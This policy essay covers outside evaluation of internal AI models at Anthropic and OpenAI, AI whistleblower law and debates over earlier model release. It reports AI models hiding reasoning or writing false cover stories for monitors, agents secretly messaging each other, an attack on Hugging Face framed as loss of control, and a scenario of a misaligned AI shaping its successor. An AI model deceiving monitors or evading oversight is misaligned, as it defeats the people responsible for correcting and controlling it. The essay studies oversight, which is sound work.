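### What METR could publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing confidential details that could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. A German repost of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence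 it could and could not discuss.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell a complete report from one that a company has cut. METR and Redwood lacked this right when they each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review this summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. If the summary didn't mention a topic, readers couldn't know whether the evaluators had found nothing wrong, had never looked, or had written about it in a passage that OpenAI removed.

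The Anthropic study gave the public an outside judgement that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The public also learned that the evidence had changed minds at METR, where the team had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Most of those who worked on the study came to believe one had happened, though they still disagreed among themselves. This is a reason to think the hidden evidence is fairly persuasive.

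The public still cannot check that judgement. The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which an official would need to judge whether the pace will keep rising in 2027. The official has only METR's statement that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, and its warning that it is not confident about this. The analysis is also unavailable to specialists in chip supply, who might notice a shortage that METR overlooked. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

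### The dispute over redactions

In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He describes the decision as a trade-off and thinks Anthropic made the right call, though the company is still weighing it.

Both reasons justify removing the same sentences, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions slow down a dangerous race and which protect Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it an unusually strong commercial interest in secrecy.

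thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were the price of getting the report at all. He also supports a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report. This would meet most of McCandlish's objection, since rivals would learn nothing from a document that congressional investigators read in private, provided nobody leaked it. A second team of evaluators could also read the full version and publish only whether it agreed with METR. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.

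### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff, systems and data. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". McCandlish says METR's November study is separate from Amodei's pledge because work on the study began earlier.

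In private, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. They have some reason to worry about security, since METR's *Updates* records two security incidents earlier this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

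One proposed safeguard would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule could apply only to individual evaluators. Even then, it would make horizon scanning harder, because someone who saw the same odd behaviour at two companies would be more likely to recognise a general hazard than two people who had each seen it once and could not discuss it.

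The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October is much closer to Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, whereas in the November study it could remove anything non-public. METR may question the redactions in public, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

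Reports differ on the limits that apply to customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Reuters reports that METR may not see them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes them as material that Anthropic can ask METR to leave out of its publications. The difference matters most for the models' design, because evaluators who can't see a new design might never know that it makes a model harder to monitor. If they could see it, they could at least take the problem into account in their conclusions.

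Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is probably the most useful term for finding hazards that nobody has listed, because an engineer can mention something strange without first deciding which category it belongs to. But six people can follow up only a small share of what happens in a large company.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic says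 that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate, which is a fair reason to limit their access at first but a weaker reason to require its approval before they publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. They will see some unreleased models and some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI says this access will let them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreed scopes leave less room for this than the statement implies:

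- **Apollo** will spend four months testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
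- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

METR has the most open-ended task. It can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but only within one training run. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo may come across some of these incidents, but no assessor is assigned to investigate them all.

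The assessors' contact with staff is also limited. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

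Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it most restricts information that staff know but have never written down, which is often what a horizon scanner most needs.

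In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server. If these terms had been in force then, the assessors would not have seen the team discussing it, because they would not have had access to Slack. A team member who was not on the approved list could have contacted Apollo, but OpenAI would have known about the contact before any substantive conversation. Apollo would then have needed OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, before publishing. METR might have found the messages on its own, but only if the agents belonged to the training run it was studying. Under Anthropic's terms, the same employee could have told METR about the messages informally.

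Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation until the company fired him. He believes OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The programme is in its first phase and may well improve, but for now it is closer to a set of short research contracts than to what Altman described. Transluce will not be able to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its review of those models will give outside scanners no warning.

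### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access but not for independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Evaluators differ in whether AI companies compensate them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies give it access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. OpenAI generally compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing power and says payment never depends on the results, according to the marketing firm Stan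 Ventures. Goodfire has a further commercial tie to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR has enough money to survive without any company's help, but it cannot study internal models unless companies give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but were unusually frank that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Even without a threat from OpenAI, an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about tone and emphasis, and readers cannot see what a blunter version would have looked like.

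More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work. These conditions are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but has no rules on how the reviews should work. Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the one-page document in late September, and Trump has called it "morally binding". OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, and thezvi considers it plausible that the assessments satisfy those commitments. If so, a company can meet its commitment to independent evaluation with a few short reviews whose scope it has agreed in advance.

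| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Can it look for unexpected hazards? | What it may tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study at Anthropic, August to October | Most of the data it requested; about 15 interviews | Only within its questions about acceleration | Its conclusions, but no non-public evidence that Anthropic redacts |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk teams see | Yes | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
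| Anthropic's lowest tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Hardly | What Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, data and staff | METR can, within one training run; the others have set topics | Varies; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Audits that cover only compliance, as those in Illinois will, would not be enough to reveal new hazards, even if a law required the audits and didn't let companies choose their auditors. How much California's auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, help horizon scanning likewise depends on whether auditors can examine internal models and report dangers that nobody has already listed.

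### Urgent warnings and the end of access

The agreements deal mainly with published reports, which are a slow way to warn people. METR needed about twelve weeks to publish its view that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. That delay is tolerable when reporting a trend, but not when a model is breaking into a hospital's network. An evaluator who discovered such a break-in would need to call the hospital and a government security agency the same day, without negotiating redactions first. A contract could name the officials an evaluator may call in an emergency and limit the call to what they need to stop the harm. The company would have little reason to object to protect trade secrets, because the hospital doesn't need to know how the company trained the model.

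Both companies' programmes are voluntary, so an evaluator has little protection if relations break down. OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access during the project for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI may never need to end an agreement early, since Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and it can decline to renew them. If evaluators had the right to announce immediately that a company had reduced or ended their access, and to state which questions remained open, outsiders would at least know what to investigate next.

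## Can employees supply the missing warnings?

Outside evaluators have to negotiate for access to internal models, but employees already have it. Employees can also notice problems that no reporting form covers. For example, an engineer who finds AI agents leaving each other messages can think it strange and ask a colleague whether it has happened before. Staff at OpenAI noticed such messages in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

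For a warning to be effective, an employee must see the problem, recognise that it matters, dare to report it, reach someone who can act, and be believed. Kwon and Casper similarly think that whistleblower protections depend on insiders recognising an issue, understanding what it means for regulators and accepting risks to their careers.

At OpenAI, the warning failed at the second step because staff did not realise how significant the messages were, so they had no reason to consider going outside the company. Whistleblower laws deal mainly with the third step, by making it safer for employees who are already worried to report. They do little when an employee sees something odd but does not recognise that it matters.

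### OpenAI's exit agreements

The third step became a public issue in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. By refusing, he risked losing shares he had already earned, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values at nearly $2 million. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that the agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no criticism of the company or had agreed not to voice it.

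OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. It told former employees that they would keep their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate open criticism. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have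 failed.

California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, has since granted part of this. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans contracts that prevent certain disclosures to officials. It does not protect employees who take their concerns to the press.

Employees still have reason to fear retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself discourages the remaining employees from speaking up.

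### California's protections

SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. Under the Labor Code provisions reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that her protected report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the way one employee was treated would discourage others from speaking up.

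The law protects a "covered employee" who reports that a catastrophic risk is putting the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger, or that her company has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier developers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as for companies' own reports: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either. An engineer who has just noticed a problem is unlikely to have an estimate of how many people it could kill. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm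 to even one person.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Labor Code defines one as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. LawAI therefore thinks that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

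This matters for horizon scanning because people often find unexpected hazards while doing something else. A researcher trying to make a model faster may be the first to see it deceive a monitor, even though monitoring is not her job. If she is not a covered employee, California protects her only when she reports a breach of the law.

That protection is still useful because SB 53 gave companies new legal duties. Any employee can report that a company has concealed a critical safety incident or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a large developer announced that none of its models could attack a hospital, an engineer who had seen one do so in a test could safely tell the attorney general. LawAI describes this as the first protection for employees who correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks, although it covers only corrections made to the authorities.

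Contractors and outside evaluators have no such protection. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of protection for contractors among the changes to the bill, along with a change that took companies' assessments of internal-use risk out of public view. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so some of the people whose job is to find dangers lack this protection.

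The anonymous channel is the part of the law most likely to pick up early signs. A large developer must tell the employee every month what it has done about her report. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If a team noticed agents exchanging messages at a company with this channel, the board could learn of it without the team having to persuade its managers first.

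But the law sets a higher standard for protection from retaliation than for using the channel. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. If the company identifies her and punishes her, she can sue under this provision only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. A weak signal may well support a good-faith belief without giving her reasonable cause for it. An employee with only a hunch is therefore safest waiting for better evidence, which is the delay that Ansoff wanted managers to avoid.

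The state's fine for violating whistleblower protections is also small. The maximum is $10,000, compared with $1 million for breaching SB 53's other rules. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.002% of a year's sales. Damages from a lawsuit are a more serious threat, but the employee has to bring the case.

### Reaching someone who can act

A covered employee can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports. An official there who reads a company's reassuring summary of the risk from internal use may therefore never see an employee's account of the same model, unless the attorney general passes it on.

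LawAI doubts that these recipients can do much. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, so the office can act when it believes it has a legal case. The office would find it harder to act on a dangerous ability that appears in a lawful test, and its lawyers would need technical help to understand the report.

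In the European Union, reports can go to the AI Office, which has more relevant expertise. In November 2025, it opened a confidential online channel for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the lack of protection for family members a real weakness in California, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

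The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. This is close to what the 2024 letter asked for.

However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored a grave danger might be breaking EU law even if the danger itself was legal. But an employee would first have to know whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, and lawyers disagree about that. The directive takes effect through the national laws of European countries, so an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for writing to the AI Office would probably have to rely on Californian law, and SB 53's list of recipients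 does not mention foreign regulators.

### The bill in Congress

No US federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee, according to the U.S. Congress record *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

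The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law is broken. This standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which the state laws' reporting rules mostly do not cover.

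| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Who gets protection | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; all employees for breaches of the law | Staff, former staff, contractors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
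| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law | Breaches of EU law | Substantial and specific dangers; weak security; breaches of federal law |
| Whom they can tell about a danger | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Employer, regulators and, in some cases, the public | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| If the employer retaliates | Damages, court orders and a fine of up to $10,000 | Remedies under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

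Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, but the bill probably would. The bill would have done less for the team that saw the agents' messages in May, because the messages were just something odd on an internal server, and the team would have struggled to describe them as a specific danger to anyone.

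### How often employees expose fraud

The evidence on corporate fraud is better than the evidence on AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They collected the cases mostly by starting from shareholder lawsuits and removing the weak ones.

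Excluding cases revealed by the companies' own management, employees exposed 17% of the frauds. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about 7%, even though finding such problems is part of their job. No group dominated, and the media and industry regulators each exposed about 13%.

Among the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

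The lower figure is probably a better guide to AI, because the federal bill offers no reward. An existing SEC programme pays for tips about securities fraud, so an employee might be paid for reporting that her company misled investors about a dangerous model, but not for reporting the danger alone. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a dangerous model. An accountant who finds invented sales knows they are wrong and can copy the invoices, whereas an AI researcher may have only a transcript that colleagues interpret differently.

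The study cannot show what share of all frauds employees expose, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and its exact percentages do not transfer to AI. It does suggest that employees find things that professional inspectors miss, and this should be at least as true of internal AI models, which far fewer inspectors examine.

### What Axios's sources add

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the journalist Mills for the report that Axios published on 24 November 2026. Their most specific claim was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write out a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Companies rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so such deception would weaken one of their main safeguards.

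Some sources thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit before safety.

The report is good evidence that people at both companies were arguing about whether to release their best models at all. Neither company denied this in the replies Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. An official who had assumed that unreleased models were harmless could drop that assumption based on Anthropic's statement.

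Readers cannot check much else in the report because it does not identify the models that hid their reasoning, the tests in which they did so or how often it happened. Sources described the models as difficult, "if not impossible", to control in tests, which could mean anything from occasional failure to complete failure. They also called the unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Brinton's estimate for Anthropic, which runs to late September, put the average gap at about two months of progress. The gap may have grown since then, or the sources may have been describing the same gap in stronger words.

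The number of sources is less informative than it seems. Some of them worked outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. The sources' accounts may also not be independent. If ten people heard about one alarming test at the same meeting, a reporter would have ten sources for a single event.

Insiders can also be wrong, as OpenAI staff were when they announced GPT-5's supposed mathematical breakthrough in 2025. Officials should therefore trust what an employee saw more than her prediction of where it will lead. If she reports that a model wrote a false explanation during a particular test, investigators can check the claim against a log, and they will know which log to request even if the report is anonymous.

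Some employees speak under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A named expert has a reputation to lose, so the statement deserves some weight. But he was quoting an essay by his chief executive, and publicly agreeing with a chief executive is much safer than contradicting him. He also named no model or incident that an outsider could investigate.

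Legislators responded quickly to the Axios report, mainly with statements. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until next year to act "absolutely indefensible," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Private interviews with congressional investigators would probably produce more detail than a televised hearing. A subpoena could also help, because a confidentiality agreement does not generally excuse a witness from answering.

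### Shares, secrets and dangerous details

Employees' shares can discourage them from speaking even when no contract does. Kokotajlo risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November, so its staff could also lose money if investors believed a warning. Its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning Axios published its report. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall, but an employee with most of her savings in the company could easily imagine that the next report might cause another.

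Resigning makes it easier to speak but ends the employee's access. Someone who left Anthropic in February, just before most staff got Claude Mythos Preview, could have described the company's practices and its older models, but not what happened in the next six weeks. Former employees can therefore tell outsiders more about how a company makes decisions than about what its newest model can do.

Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. An employee might want to prove that a model can break into hospital software by handing over the full record of the test, but an attacker could use that record as instructions. Sending it to a newspaper would be reckless. This risk is the best argument for laws that steer employees towards officials, but the argument holds only if the officials have a secure way to receive the material and specialists who can understand it. An employee who doubts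 that they do might reasonably describe only the type of weakness and the date of the test, and let investigators obtain the rest from the company.

### Fewer witnesses

Secrecy inside a company also reduces the number of people who could warn outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a hazard has a 5% chance of warning someone outside, and that they decide independently. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the company restricts the project to ten people, the chance falls to 40%, and with three it falls to 14%. For ten people to bring the chance back to 92%, each would need a 23% chance of speaking, more than four times the original figure.

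Colleagues do not decide independently. One person's warning may encourage others, and a manager's reassurance may silence a whole team. A small team may also consist of the people the company trusts most to keep quiet, and the fall would then be steeper than the one calculated from the formula.

AI research automation could unintentionally reduce the number of employees who are able to notice problems. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may employ fewer human researchers as AI takes over more of the work. Those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of code and experiments needed to spot errors, and they would have more output to review. An engineer who supervises a hundred agents may never open the folder where one of them has added a strange file, which she might have noticed at once if she had written the code herself. Better legal protection would not help in that case,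 because she would not know there was anything to report.

On the other hand, AI systems leave far more extensive records of their work than people do. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. Chan and colleagues think this could make AI research easier to oversee, provided that companies spend the time they save on oversight. For outsiders, the records would only partly replace human witnesses. They may contain evidence of a hazard that no employee noticed, but they belong to the company, and an investigator has to know that something happened before she can request the right ones.

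## Would earlier release be better than more reporting?

Disclosure duties, access for officials and evaluators, and warnings from employees are all meant to replace the signals that a release would produce. Another approach is to release models sooner so that outsiders can examine them directly. This would restore more signals than any report could, but it would also give criminals and rival companies earlier access to the models' capabilities.

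### The argument against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from around the end of June 2026, argues that some well-meant safety measures may be doing harm. It tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release without also slowing its development and internal use. The post appeared on AI Futures Notes, a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, but it gives only its author's views.

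The argument is that a new model used inside the company helps staff build a more capable successor, and shapes the successor's goals before it is released. If the older model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, a safety test just before the successor's release would come too late, even though a catastrophe might not happen until the successor is on the market. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI automates research in late 2027 and builds a successor that company and government leaders defer to by December. The public is months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response.

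This reasoning assumes that AI does most of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that AI mostly assisted them, so people still had chances to notice a fault before it reached the next model. They will have fewer chances as AI takes over more of the work. Even then, the reasoning supports controls on internal use and does not show that release would help.

AI Futures Notes bases its case for earlier release on the premise that society understands AI better, and reacts sooner, when people can use the best models. The history of Claude Mythos Preview supports this only in part. After the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers, Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*. The Trump administration was soon considering government reviews of powerful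 models, so an announcement and a limited release seem to have been enough to get officials' attention. But the officials were reacting to a danger Anthropic had already described, and discovering one the company had missed would probably take many more users.

The argument also requires the harm from misuse to be fairly small. AI Futures Notes calls the risk of catastrophic misuse of Mythos-level models "quite low". It suggests that delaying release reduces misuse over weeks or months, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run, when society's general preparedness matters more. Its judgement of the risk was about the models that existed in June. Companies have since built stronger ones, and their employees disagree about whether releasing them would be safe.

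### Using only released models for research

Brinton would require companies to use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He thinks the delay between internal use and public release harms transparency and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. In his view, the rule would not badly damage their revenue or make the United States lose its lead over China, but it would not be enough on its own to control the pace of progress.

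Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a stricter version in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), which would require the model to be on public release for at least 90 days before it could be used this way. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before releasing it.

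Both proposals assume that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. Patel compares using such a model only internally to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because it cannot be trusted in the park. The assumption is convincing if a company withholds a model because the model deceives the people monitoring it. It is weaker if the model behaves well but would explain to any customer how to make a biological weapon. Such a model might still do honest work on training code for a small group of trusted staff.

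AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of the essay persuasive but is less convinced that a trouble-free period on the market would show that a model is safe to use for building its successors. Customers do not give a model access to an AI company's training systems, so they cannot see how it would behave there.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same model. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable was available to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Outsiders with Fable could learn a lot about the abilities the two share, but much less about how Mythos behaves without those safeguards. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, therefore treats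 safeguards that do not apply to insiders as a separate gap from late release. Patel also suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research. That would make them less useful to rivals, but it would also stop outsiders from measuring the ability most relevant to acceleration.

Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap to grow. Releasing a model requires legal work, secure arrangements with cloud providers and extra training in tasks such as slide design, none of which helps a company's research. Customers may also matter less than they did. AdamYedidia reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for about a third of Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. This is an investor's estimate, but if it is roughly right, competition for customers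 will put less pressure on Anthropic to release its best models.

Neither rule would make reporting unnecessary. An official would still need the company's records to check which model and version its researchers had used.

### What a release would spread

The strongest objection to early release is that nobody can take back an ability once attackers have used it. This objection is stronger for some hazards than for others. If a model finds flaws in software, defenders can use the same model to repair them. Krikorian, who speaks for some of these defenders as chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, argues on these grounds in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that locking down powerful models does not make people safer. Defence against biological weapons is probably harder, although companies can more easily make a model refuse requests for help with such weapons without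 hindering defenders.

AI Futures Notes considers a strategy almost the opposite of its own, in which public models are always kept well behind internal ones so that defenders with early access have the largest possible advantage. This might work best against misuse in the near term. But it would be expensive, and if public models later improved suddenly, society would be less prepared than if it had seen each step.

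Release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train a cheaper one on its answers (distillation). AI Futures Notes calls the resulting acceleration of AI research plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. Companies clearly take this risk seriously. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff were using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on LessWrong. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for channels through which developers can report distillation attacks to the government. Theft of the weights is a separate problem, since customers normally reach a model through an interface that doesn't give them the weights, and release mainly adds to that risk by showing thieves which models are worth stealing.

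Brinton's claim that secrecy intensifies the race is harder to test. OpenAI attempted the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing an exaggerated rumour about someone else's results, which suggests that secrecy can provoke a rival. But one episode cannot show whether rumours speed companies up more than access to each other's best models would.

Supporters of earlier release can cite Anthropic's comment to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" against anyone who treats holding a model back as the cautious default. Opponents can reply that the risks of theft and misuse by staff would remain after release, and that the public could then misuse the model too. Anthropic drew neither conclusion. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training", which is an argument for safety requirements long before release.

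### Two restrictions in June 2026

The US government twice restricted access to a new model that month, and both restrictions affected outsiders more than insiders.

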